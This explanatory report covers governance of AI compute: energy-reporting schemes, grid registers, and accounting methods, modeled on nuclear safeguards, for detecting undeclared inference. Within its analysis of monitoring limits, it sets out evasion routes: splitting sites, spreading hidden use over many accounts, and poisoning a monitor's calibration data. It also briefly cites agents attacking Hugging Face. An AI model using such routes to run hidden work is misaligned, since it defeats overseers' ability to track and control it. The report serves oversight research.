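The AI laws that followed mostly regulate models and the companies that develop them. Under the EU's AI Act, a model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train is presumed to pose systemic risk, which brings extra duties. Developers of general-purpose models must document the computation used for training and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. The documentation form in the EU's voluntary code of practice also includes the computation needed for a benchmark inference task. That figure would help an analyst estimate how much energy a request uses, but it goes to regulators and covers one standard task, not the developer's total use.

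California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must report serious safety incidents, and the largest must also publish their safety procedures and summarize for the state how they assessed catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Internal use is inference, so this requirement is more relevant to inference deployments than anything in the cluster test. But a developer can summarize a risk assessment without giving the number of agents it runs or the chips they use. New York's RAISE Act is similar, and its main duties begin in January 2027.

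China requires companies that offer generative AI to the public to register their services and pass a security assessment of matters such as training data and the content of answers.

None of these four sets of rules requires a company to report how much computing it uses to serve its models. The provider with 500,000 H100-equivalents could serve an open model worldwide without crossing a training threshold, because it would not have trained the model.

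### Lower thresholds in treaty proposals

Proposals for international agreements set much lower limits, from 10¹⁸ operations per second down to 16 H100-equivalents in the draft by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues. A lower limit makes it harder to split a fleet into exempt sites, but gives inspectors many more sites to watch. The table uses 8-bit speed and H100 server power, and assumes a world stock of 40 million H100-equivalents.

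| Threshold | H100s | IT power | Most sites the world's stock could fill at this size | Sites needed to keep 500,000 H100-equivalents at or below it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ operations per second | 50,500 | 64 MW | about 800 | 10 |
| 10¹⁸ operations per second | 505 | 0.64 MW | about 79,000 | 990 |
| 16 H100-equivalents | 16 | 0.02 MW | 2.5 million | 31,250 |

The real number of sites would be far below these maximums, because ownership is concentrated. If the 54% of the world's capacity outside Epoch AI's 86 sites were in sites averaging 5,000 H100-equivalents, a threshold of 10¹⁸ would add about 4,300 sites to those 86. Inspectors could visit that many, but they would first have to find out which of the world's 10,000 to 30,000 data centers above 0.1 megawatts contain AI chips.

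The strictest rule would change where people keep their chips. A university with 40 H100s, for example, would probably move them into a shared, monitored building rather than host inspectors itself. The number of sites to monitor would then depend mostly on how many owners insisted on their own building.

No threshold in this range stops someone from running a capable model. Sixteen H100s, which fit in two ordinary servers, have 1.28 terabytes of fast memory, and DeepSeek-R1 takes up only about 0.7 terabytes in 8-bit form. At the speeds in the earlier estimates, the two servers might generate 0.5 to 2.4 billion tokens a day. With a threshold of 16, a small unreported service remains easy to run, but a large one is impractical because its operator would need tens of thousands of separate sites.

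### Europe's reporting scheme

Energy rules already cover sites about as small as those the 10¹⁸ threshold would cover. The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive applies to data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power, enough for roughly 400 to 600 H100-equivalents. Operators must report floor area, total electricity use, electricity used by IT equipment, water use, reused heat, renewable energy and data traffic. The first reports were due by September 2024, and later ones have been due each May.

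A regulator with these reports could calculate how heavily each site uses its equipment. For example, a site with 30 megawatts of installed IT power that used 160,000 megawatt-hours of IT electricity in a year drew an average of 18 megawatts, or 61% of its capacity. But operators do not have to separate AI from other computing, or inference from training. The Commission also publishes only national and EU totals.

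In its first assessment, published in 2025, the Commission estimated that only about a third of the data centers required to report had done so. A site's absence from the database was therefore weak evidence that its operator was hiding it. Data centers that serve only defense or civil protection are exempt, which would be a serious gap in a search for state projects.

### The American surveys

The Congressional Research Service notes that no legally binding US energy standards apply specifically to private data centers. In 2024 the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Department of Energy's statistical agency, used emergency powers to begin a survey of cryptocurrency mines. Reuters reports that the agency halted the survey after two mining companies sued, claiming the survey was rushed and invasive. Under the settlement, EIA agreed to destroy the answers it had already received.

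The agency moved more slowly with data centers. In March 2026 EIA (2026) announced three voluntary pilot studies in Texas, Washington state, and Northern Virginia and Washington, DC, and identified 196 companies to approach. Each company would report on at least one data center. In an April letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren, EIA (2026) explained that its type of federal approval requires such pilots to be voluntary. It planned to finish a second round in at least three more states by the end of September, then conduct a mandatory national survey. The letter lists questions on electricity use, on-site generation, PUE, servers and the type of data center, but none on how much of the work is training or inference.

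On November 27, 2026, EIA proposed a national survey, Form EIA-872. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that it would cover US data centers with an IT design capacity of at least 1 megawatt and collect data each year on the previous year. EIA expects 1,400 responses and intends to publish only combined figures. The official notice does not list the questions or specify whether responses would be mandatory. Comments close on January 26, 2027, and EIA plans to run the survey in 2027.

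Whether the survey is mandatory could matter more than the size threshold. At the response rate of the earlier voluntary federal pilot, nine in 50, EIA would hear from about 250 of the 1,400. At the Texas audit's 95% response rate, reported in KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026), it would hear from 1,330. But the Texas projects had an unusual reason to cooperate, since most were seeking grid connections while the state had paused approvals for the largest.

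EIA may not need a new law to compel answers. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley argued in their March letter to the agency, published by Warren's office, that a 1974 act already lets EIA demand data from facilities that use large amounts of energy. Maksimov still wants Congress to require the survey, because a new administrator or a budget cut could end a program that depends only on the agency's stated intentions.

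A 1-megawatt threshold would cover all 20 sites of the hypothetical provider, and also a fleet of a hundred 1-megawatt sites. According to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, a campus whose buildings share power and cooling would count as one facility, so an operator could not avoid reporting by dividing a campus into small buildings. It could still build separate sites of 0.9 megawatts. An operator determined to hide would presumably not file at all, and the survey would help find its sites only if someone compared the filings with a separate list, such as utilities' records of large customers.

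### The 50-megawatt register

Electricity regulators are also building registers of large customers so that they can plan for them and reduce their use in an emergency. The best known belongs to PJM, whose grid covers 13 states and Washington, DC. The register has a threshold of 50 megawatts, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate electricity markets, approved it.

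PJM (2026) proposed the register to FERC on August 13. It would include any customer with a combined peak load of at least 50 megawatts at one electrical site. Affiliated facilities within a one-mile radius would count as one site, which PJM says is meant to stop companies from splitting a large load into small ones. The rule works against a divided campus but doesn't affect the provider with 20 cities, whose sites would each draw 24 to 46 megawatts including cooling and are much more than a mile apart. PJM says it is still discussing the case of unrelated companies on neighboring plots whose loads add up to 50 megawatts.

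The companies that sell the electricity, rather than the data centers, have to supply most of the information. According to Kearney's *Une commission américaine approuve le registre des centres de données*, a translated Reuters report, this includes each site's location, opening date, schedule of load increases, electricity suppliers and backup generation. States, utilities, PJM's market monitor and FERC may see the entries, subject to confidentiality rules, and PJM may publish combined data. PJM would learn when a site is due to reach full load, but not what it computes.

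FERC approved the register on October 9 and let PJM begin work on it three days later, according to T&D World's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers ‘Maximum Gen Alert’*. *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026) reports that FERC rejected PJM's main planned use of the data, which was to cut power first to large new customers that had not brought their own generation. FERC said the plan intruded on the states' authority and might discriminate against those customers.

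A threshold of 50 megawatts leaves out many data centers. A Harvard-led study confirmed 403 US hyperscale sites, and Tom's Hardware's *403 hyperscale US data centers used staggering 82 Terawatts of electricity* gives their median capacity as 36 megawatts, so more than half would fall below the threshold, although the one-mile rule would combine some of them. The study's data end in April 2025, and many newer campuses are far larger, so the register should cover a larger share of new capacity than of existing capacity.

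A national register may follow, because FERC has ordered the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid, to develop criteria for registering operators of large computing loads. 商傳媒 reports that NERC has proposed standards for loads that draw at least 50 megawatts at 100 kilovolts or more. Maksimov explains that registration would produce better data than a yearly survey because registered companies would have to supply computer models of how their sites behave and real-time profiles of their power use. Utilities could use the profiles to see daily cycles and sudden drops, which a yearly total doesn't show.

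### Adding data centers to the utilities' own returns

US utilities report their sales to EIA each year on Form 861. According to Grist's *Data centers’ electricity use is soaring*, surveys of this kind generally divide customers only into residential, commercial, industrial and transportation, so data centers are counted with shops and offices. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act would direct EIA to measure data centers' electricity use. 商傳媒, relaying foreign news reports, says that Congress passed the bill on December 1, 2026, and that it requires EIA to add computing loads to Form 861. Because this account is second-hand and Grist described the bill as still before the Senate, its passage and exact terms remain uncertain.

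The change would be valuable because utilities meter the electricity use that researchers have to estimate. The Harvard-led study calculated that 142 sites in Virginia used about 15% of the state's electricity. Dominion Energy, the state's largest utility, estimates that data centers bought 28% of what its Virginia subsidiary sold last year. The two percentages cover different territories, years and sets of buildings, but the researchers probably missed a large part of the load.

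Form 861 would also leave out electricity that a data center generates for itself, because the form records sales. Utilities would have to know which of their commercial customers are data centers, which is easy for a 100-megawatt campus and harder for a 1-megawatt tenant in an office building. But EIA publishes Form 861 data by utility, so if a small rural utility served only one data center, the new category would show that site's yearly electricity use unless EIA withheld the number.

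| Scheme | Smallest site covered | Would the 20-site provider appear? | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data center reports | 0.5 MW of IT power | Yes, if the sites were in the EU | Totals for countries and the EU |
| Form EIA-872 (proposed) | 1 MW of IT power | Yes | National statistics |
| Form 861 (if changed) | No minimum known | Yes, within each utility's total | Probably sales by utility |
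| PJM's register | 50 MW within a mile | No | Combined data, if confidentiality allows |
| Texas audit | 25 MW, if seeking a connection | Probably most sites | A combined report, plus volunteers' answers |

### Reporting training and inference separately

A government could add a question to any of these schemes asking operators how much of their electricity goes to training and how much to inference. Maksimov argues for this mainly because it would help grid operators, since the two kinds of work load the grid differently. Grid operators who know the mix can keep the right amount of generation in reserve, which saves money if they would otherwise keep too much and prevents blackouts if they would otherwise keep too little.

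The question would help analysts even more. If they knew inference's exact share of AI computing, the range for the world's inference electricity use in 2026 would narrow from a factor of 3.4 to about 2.4. A combined figure for each country would be enough, without published data on individual sites.

The burden of reporting is the weakest objection to these rules. EIA expects Form EIA-872 to take a total of 12,200 hours, or 8.7 hours and about $830 per response. That is little compared with the roughly $25 million worth of chips in a 1-megawatt site full of H100s. Texas asked for much more, over 250 questions by KEDT's count, and almost everyone still answered.

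Secrecy is a more serious obstacle. After collecting the Texas answers in confidence, ERCOT asked the developers of more than 400 projects for permission to publish each project's energy use, water use, noise and coordinates. By December 3, only six had agreed. ERCOT thought exact locations might be the problem and offered to publish the county instead, but it refused to let companies choose which other answers to release.

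Inference data would be more sensitive than most of this. A competitor that knew a provider had used 1 terawatt-hour for inference in a year, and assumed a mean of 0.5 watt-hours per request, could calculate that the provider answers about 5.5 billion requests a day. Maksimov answers that EIA can remove names and combine the figures before publishing them. This works for a country with dozens of large operators, but less well for a small region with two, because each could subtract its own figure from the total to find the other's.

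The hardest objection is that nobody has settled what counts as inference. Suppose an AI company uses 100 megawatts as follows:

- 50 megawatts answer customers' requests.
- 10 megawatts run the company's own coding agents.
- 24 megawatts generate attempts for reinforcement learning.
- 16 megawatts update models' parameters.

Inference takes 84% of the power if it is defined by what the chips do, 60% if it covers only the use of finished models, and 50% if it covers only service to customers. Two companies with identical operations could therefore honestly report 84% and 50%.

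Users of the data also need different definitions. A grid planner cares how the load behaves, so would count the 24 megawatts that generate attempts as inference. An analyst measuring how much electricity AI services use would count them as part of developing a model. A form with four lines, one for each item in the list, would serve both and would also show the company's internal agents.

Regulators could check the total on such a form against the utility's meter, but not the division into four lines. If a law restricted training but not inference, a company would have a reason to report training power as inference, and inspectors would need measurements at the chips to detect it. Companies would have less reason to lie on a purely statistical survey, and even rough answers would be better than none.

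The form would also have to go to a company that knows how the chips were used. EIA's proposal is for data center facilities, but sometimes only a tenant or cloud customer has that information. Five American companies own 71% of AI computing capacity. A few staff at each could report the company's own use, but they would have to ask customers about the capacity it rents out.

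## Finding unexplained use while commercial demand grows

Reports of a site's total computing help to find hidden work only when someone compares them with a list of what the computing was for. An inspector can add up the accelerator-hours a site could have supplied, subtract the hours that somebody can explain, and investigate the rest:

- Remainder = accelerator-hours available − accelerator-hours accounted for

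Suppose a site has 7.2 million accelerator-hours in a month. Customers' bills explain 4.3 million, the operator's own projects 1.4 million, and repairs and idle time 0.9 million. The remaining 0.6 million hours equal about 833 accelerators running all month. Those accelerators may have run an undeclared model, or somebody may have kept poor repair records. The same subtraction, applied to chips instead of hours, left about a million H100-equivalents that nobody can trace to an owner.

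### Material unaccounted for

Nuclear inspectors have used this method for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, calls the remainder "material unaccounted for", or MUF. DOE's *Material Unaccounted for*, a glossary entry from the US Department of Energy, gives the formula:

- MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the stock inspectors measure at the start of a period, X is what arrived, Y is what left, and PE is the stock at the end. A plant that starts with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 50 and ships 45 should have 105. If inspectors measure 103, the MUF is 2 kilograms.

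At a plant that handles countable items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, the MUF should be zero, and any other value needs investigating. Some MUF is normal at plants that process powders and liquids, because every measurement has an error and the process makes exact accounting impossible. Inspectors therefore combine the measurement errors of the four terms into a standard error, the typical size of the error in the MUF. If each measurement in the example has an independent uncertainty of 0.5%, the standard error is 0.8 kilograms. The missing 2 kilograms are then 2.5 standard errors, which is suspicious but not proof of theft.

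Inspectors also need to know how large a loss matters. The IAEA's safeguards glossary defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Such a loss is hard to notice at a large plant. If a plant processes 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, a measurement error of 0.1% equals a significant quantity. The glossary lists "diversion into MUF", which means hiding a loss within the expected error, as a concealment method. It also describes protracted diversion, a series of small removals that add up to a significant quantity.

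The IAEA therefore backs up its accounts with seals, cameras and inspections. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a similar mix for AI, including identity checks on cloud customers, tracking of critical components, tamper-resistant chip readings and audits of data centers. It credits the IAEA's system with finding discrepancies in North Korea's declarations in the 1990s and undeclared enrichment facilities in Iran in the early 2000s. Only the North Korean case is an example of detection through accounting. Iran's enrichment plant was missing from the accounts, and an exile group made it public in 2002, before inspectors visited.

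### Accelerator-hours leave no stock

An inspector can count chips, like fuel assemblies, and expect a difference of zero. Accelerator-hours can't be counted this way, because nothing remains of an hour once it has passed, whether the chip was busy or idle. The beginning and ending physical inventories, PB and PE, are therefore both zero, so the formula loses the two terms that inspectors can check by measuring again, as they can by reweighing plutonium.

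Stored requests could partly replace the missing stock. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* estimates that keeping prompts and outputs for later checks would add about 0.01% or less to the cost of inference. An inspector could rerun a sample of requests and check that the answers match, provided the operator had fixed every source of randomness, such as the random numbers a model uses to choose its next word. Storing only a random sample, for a few days, would limit the exposure of customers' private data.

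An unauthorized model can also do harm as soon as it runs, whereas diverted nuclear material must first be converted into weapon parts. The IAEA estimates that this conversion takes 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium, and it uses these estimates to decide how quickly inspectors must detect a diversion. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face over three days, so a monthly balance would have come too late.

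There is also no agreed significant quantity for inference. Two servers can run a capable model, while a service for millions of people needs thousands, so the amount that matters depends on the harm the inspector wants to prevent.

Even with good records, the inspector may have to convert declared work into hours:

- Hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × efficiency)

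Efficiency here means the share of a chip's peak speed that a job achieves, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* puts at anywhere from below 1% to about 90%. Suppose the operator of 10,000 H100s declares 2 × 10²⁵ operations for the month, and the inspector assumes 50% efficiency. The declaration accounts for 5.6 million of the 7.2 million chip-hours. If the operator is honest but achieved only 40%, the work really took 7.0 million chip-hours, and the missing 1.4 million would look like nearly 2,000 H100s running secretly. Assuming a lower efficiency would clear this operator, but it would also let a dishonest one hide work. The paper suggests that inspectors could help operators reach the assumed efficiency.

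Scher and Thiergart point out that chips often repeat operations during training to save memory, so a run declared at 10²⁵ operations may have used 1.5 × 10²⁵. Inference does not normally repeat operations this way, which removes one source of error.

### How large an unexplained load must be

An observer without complete records can only compare the site's metered load with a forecast. An unexplained load is noticeable if:

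- Unexplained load > k × standard error of the forecast

The observer chooses k. If forecast errors follow a bell curve and the observer checks once a day, a k of 2 gives a false alarm about every six weeks, and a k of 3 about every two years.

If a site is forecast to draw 500 megawatts, with a standard error of 5%, or 25 megawatts, then at a k of 3 the alarm goes off only when measured use exceeds the forecast by more than 75 megawatts. An unexplained load of exactly 75 megawatts would be missed half the time, because the forecast is as likely to be too high as too low. To have a 95% chance of setting off the alarm, the load would have to reach about 116 megawatts.

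xAI's Colossus provides a way to convert this into accelerators. According to Blockport's *Anthropic Says 80x Growth After Taking Over Colossus 1* (2026), it has more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs and over 300 megawatts of power capacity, or about 1.4 kilowatts per GPU. At that ratio, 75 megawatts would run about 55,000 accelerators.

If the chips were H200s, each could generate the 556 tokens per second that NVIDIA reported for DeepSeek-R1. Eight H200s have enough memory for one copy of that model, so the hidden load could be nearly 7,000 copies. At 20 tokens per second per answer, each copy could write about 220 answers at once, and all the copies together about 1.5 million. If the load came from agents instead, and each used roughly a kilowatt, as estimated from Hausfather's logs, 75 megawatts would support about 75,000 of them.

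The table repeats the calculation for other forecast errors. The 26% row roughly matches the accuracy of Epoch AI's estimates of a site's IT power, 80% of which should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

| Standard error of the forecast | Smallest noticeable load (k = 3) | Accelerators | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15 MW | 11,000 | 15,000 |
| 5% | 75 MW | 55,000 | 75,000 |
| 26% | 390 MW | 286,000 | 390,000 |

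Watching for longer helps if the errors change from week to week. Averaging 16 independent weeks would cut a 5% error to 1.25% and the smallest noticeable load to about 19 megawatts. But a forecast that underestimates customers' growth in January will probably underestimate it in February too, and averaging does not remove that error.

### How fast legitimate demand grows

Google has published some of the best figures on demand. Its models processed 9.7 trillion tokens a month in 2024, 480 trillion in 2025 and over 3.2 quadrillion in 2026, according to Spider's Web's *Google pokazał swoją potęgę* (2026), a Polish report on the company's May conference. Monthly use grew 49-fold in the first year and about sevenfold in the second. Extending the first year's growth rate would have given a forecast of about 24 quadrillion for 2026.

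*Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that customers' direct use of Google's models grew by 40% in the three months to October. *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's next leap depends on building* (The Decoder, 2026) gives cloud revenue figures for the second quarter.

| Measure | Earlier | Later | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's tokens per month | 480 trillion (May 2025) | over 3.2 quadrillion (May 2026) | 6.7-fold in a year |
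| Customers' direct use of Google's models, tokens a minute | 19 billion (May 2026) | nearly 32 billion (October 2026) | 1.7-fold in five months |
| Gemini app, monthly users | 400 million (May 2025) | 900 million (May 2026) | 2.3-fold in a year |
| Google Cloud, quarterly revenue | $13.6 billion (Q2 2025) | $24.8 billion (Q2 2026) | 1.8-fold in a year |
| Anthropic, annualized revenue | $9 billion (end of 2025) | over $30 billion (by May 2026) | 3.3-fold in about four months |

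No single row predicts electricity use. Google's tokens grew almost three times as fast as the users of its app, and the world's stock of accelerators grew about 2.5-fold a year. Better chips and software, along with a shift towards tokens that need less compute, must account for much of the difference. An observer who assumed that power grows in line with tokens would greatly overestimate the load, and one who relied on the number of users might underestimate it.

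Even a company with full access to its own records can badly misjudge demand. Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth in 2026, but Fortune (2026) reports that its revenue and usage grew at an annualized rate of 80-fold in the first quarter. Over one quarter, the planned rate would have multiplied usage by 10^0.25, or 1.78, while the actual rate multiplied it by 80^0.25, or 2.99, so usage ended the quarter about 1.7 times as high as planned. The revenue figures are consistent with a roughly threefold increase, since three times $9 billion is $27 billion.

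If Anthropic had planned for a 500-megawatt load at the end of that quarter, and energy per unit of usage had stayed the same, its customers would have needed about 840 megawatts. The extra 340 megawatts would all come from legitimate use, but would be more than four times the 75 megawatts that sets off the alarm. A site cannot draw more than its capacity, so part of such a forecasting error shows up as slow replies and usage limits. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a developer conference that the growth was "the reason we have had difficulties with compute".

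### Other reasons a load changes

A new model can change a provider's workload within days. Gemini 4 Neon launched on November 18, 2026, and had processed 100 trillion API tokens by December 4, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says Gemini 4 Neon Processed 100 Trillion API Tokens* (2026). That averages about 4.3 billion tokens a minute, or 14% of the October rate for all of Google's models. Some of this use must have replaced use of older models, but the token count does not show how much.

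Price cuts make revenue a poor guide to computing load. If a provider halves its price and customers use three times as many tokens, revenue rises by 50% while computing load roughly triples.

Longer agent tasks can raise the load without adding requests. A million chat prompts an hour, at Google's median of 0.24 watt-hours per prompt, draw 0.24 megawatts. If one prompt in a hundred became an agent task, at Hausfather's figure of 150 watt-hours per task, the draw would rise to 1.7 megawatts.

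Replacing chips or improving software has the opposite effect, because the same load then produces more output. If a provider achieved the 2.7-fold gain that NVIDIA reported on unchanged hardware while demand stayed flat, it would need only 37% of its accelerators to serve the same customers. It could use the other 63% for unrecorded work, and the utility would measure the same load as before.

Changes in utilization are probably the most common source of error. In the simulation by Vercellino and colleagues, raising the share of busy servers from 60% to 70% increased average power by about 13%. On a 500-megawatt load, that is an increase of 63 megawatts, almost enough to set off the alarm. A provider could cause such a change by moving customers from another city, and an observer watching only one of the two sites would not know why the load had risen.

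### What narrows the error

A provider can avoid most of the forecasting problem by comparing its metered energy use with its own usage records. Anthropic underestimated demand, but it had token counts and bills for every customer request, so the underestimate would not have appeared as unexplained energy use. The remaining error comes mainly from converting tokens into energy. A utility or a member of the public lacks the usage records and has to forecast demand.

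Combining several estimates reduces the error if their errors are independent. A provider might calculate the expected load once from its token logs and once from the activity sensors in its chips. If each estimate has a standard error of 5%, their average has a standard error of 3.5%, and the smallest noticeable load falls from 75 to 53 megawatts. Four such estimates would bring it down to 38 megawatts. The gain is smaller if two estimates rely on the same uncertain number, such as the energy used per cached token, because averaging cannot correct an error they share.

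Checks on individual accounts are much more sensitive than checks on a whole site. Suppose the 500 megawatts serve 10,000 customers of equal size, each averaging 50 kilowatts and typically varying by 15 kilowatts. The 1.2 megawatts that the Hugging Face agents may have needed would be a twentieth of one standard error for the site, but 80 standard errors for a single customer's account if all of it ran through that account. A thief could hide the use by spreading it over a thousand accounts, at 1.2 kilowatts each.

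Comparing accounts also separates growth that customers share from changes in one account. If the 10,000 customers varied independently, their variations would mostly cancel, and the site's total would be uncertain by only 1.5 megawatts. A forecast error of 25 megawatts must therefore come mostly from causes that affect many customers at once, such as a new model. An account whose use triples while similar accounts grow by 10% is worth asking about, even when total demand is growing very fast.

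Inspections based on declared schedules do not depend on demand. An operator would state in advance which racks will serve customers, train models or be off, and inspectors would compare the schedule with measurements. Kimpson's monitor is the closest test of the idea. After learning only what the declared work looked like, it flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second recordings that contained hidden training, across five methods of disguise. An operator could sabotage it by training secretly while inspectors recorded the declared work. Adding 18 recordings of training to the 340 used to set the alarm threshold, or 90 seconds to about 28 minutes, made the monitor miss one kind of disguised training completely. Inspectors who tested it with an ordinary training job would not have noticed, because it still caught more than 99% of ordinary training.

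The undeclared AI work in Kimpson's tests of the monitor was always training. The monitor would probably not flag undeclared inference on a chip that the operator has declared for inference, because the activity would look normal. A schedule could still expose undeclared inference on racks that are supposed to be off.

| Check | Who could do it | What could escape |
|---|---|---|
| Meter against records of use | The provider, or a regulator that can demand both | Work that the provider conceals in its records |
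| Meter against a forecast | The utility | Loads within a few standard errors, and power made on site |
| Several independent estimates | A regulator and, more roughly, the public | Mistakes that the estimates share |
| Each account against its history and similar accounts | The provider | Use spread over many accounts, and the provider's own projects |
| Measurements against a declared schedule | Inspectors with access to the site | Undeclared inference that resembles declared inference |

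An unexplained remainder is only a reason to ask questions. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends that inspectors first request clarification, perhaps through a permanent commission like those that arms-control treaties have used. If the answer does not settle the matter, they could investigate that site or group of employees more intensively than would be practical everywhere. Honest operators would also have a reason to keep good records, since an investigation would be costly and disruptive.

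### Whether scarcity exposes waste

A provider that is short of accelerators may discover some unexplained use without inspectors, because it has a reason to find out what each accelerator is doing. At an illustrative $3 per accelerator-hour, the 55,000 accelerators in the earlier example could earn about $4 million a day. Capacity was short in 2026, when Anthropic struggled to serve its customers and Alphabet said in July that demand was still growing faster than its investment.

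Physical limits also leave less room for hidden work on busy chips. In the calculations by Kimpson and colleagues, hidden work has to fit into the time that declared work leaves free. That room is greatest when declared work fills a little under half of the machine, and there is none when declared work actually fills the whole machine.

Inference sites rarely come close to using all their servers around the clock, even during a shortage, because they need spare capacity for the busiest hours. Customers compete for accelerators during those hours, so a hidden job that ran only at night would not displace anyone.

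A chip shortage also makes the provider focus on idle chips. An accelerator running an unauthorized model is busy, so it looks well used on a utilization chart. To find it, the provider has to determine what the work was for, which is harder for the company's internal agents than for paying customers.

Adding capacity to relieve a shortage can also make use harder to account for. Anthropic's agreement for Colossus was due to add more than 220,000 GPUs within weeks. Hardware arriving that quickly changes both the available hours and the normal pattern of use, so there is little history to compare an unusual load against. When customers reserve capacity, the provider has no motive to look for stolen time, because they pay for the hours however the servers are used. A customer might notice the theft if its own jobs slowed down.
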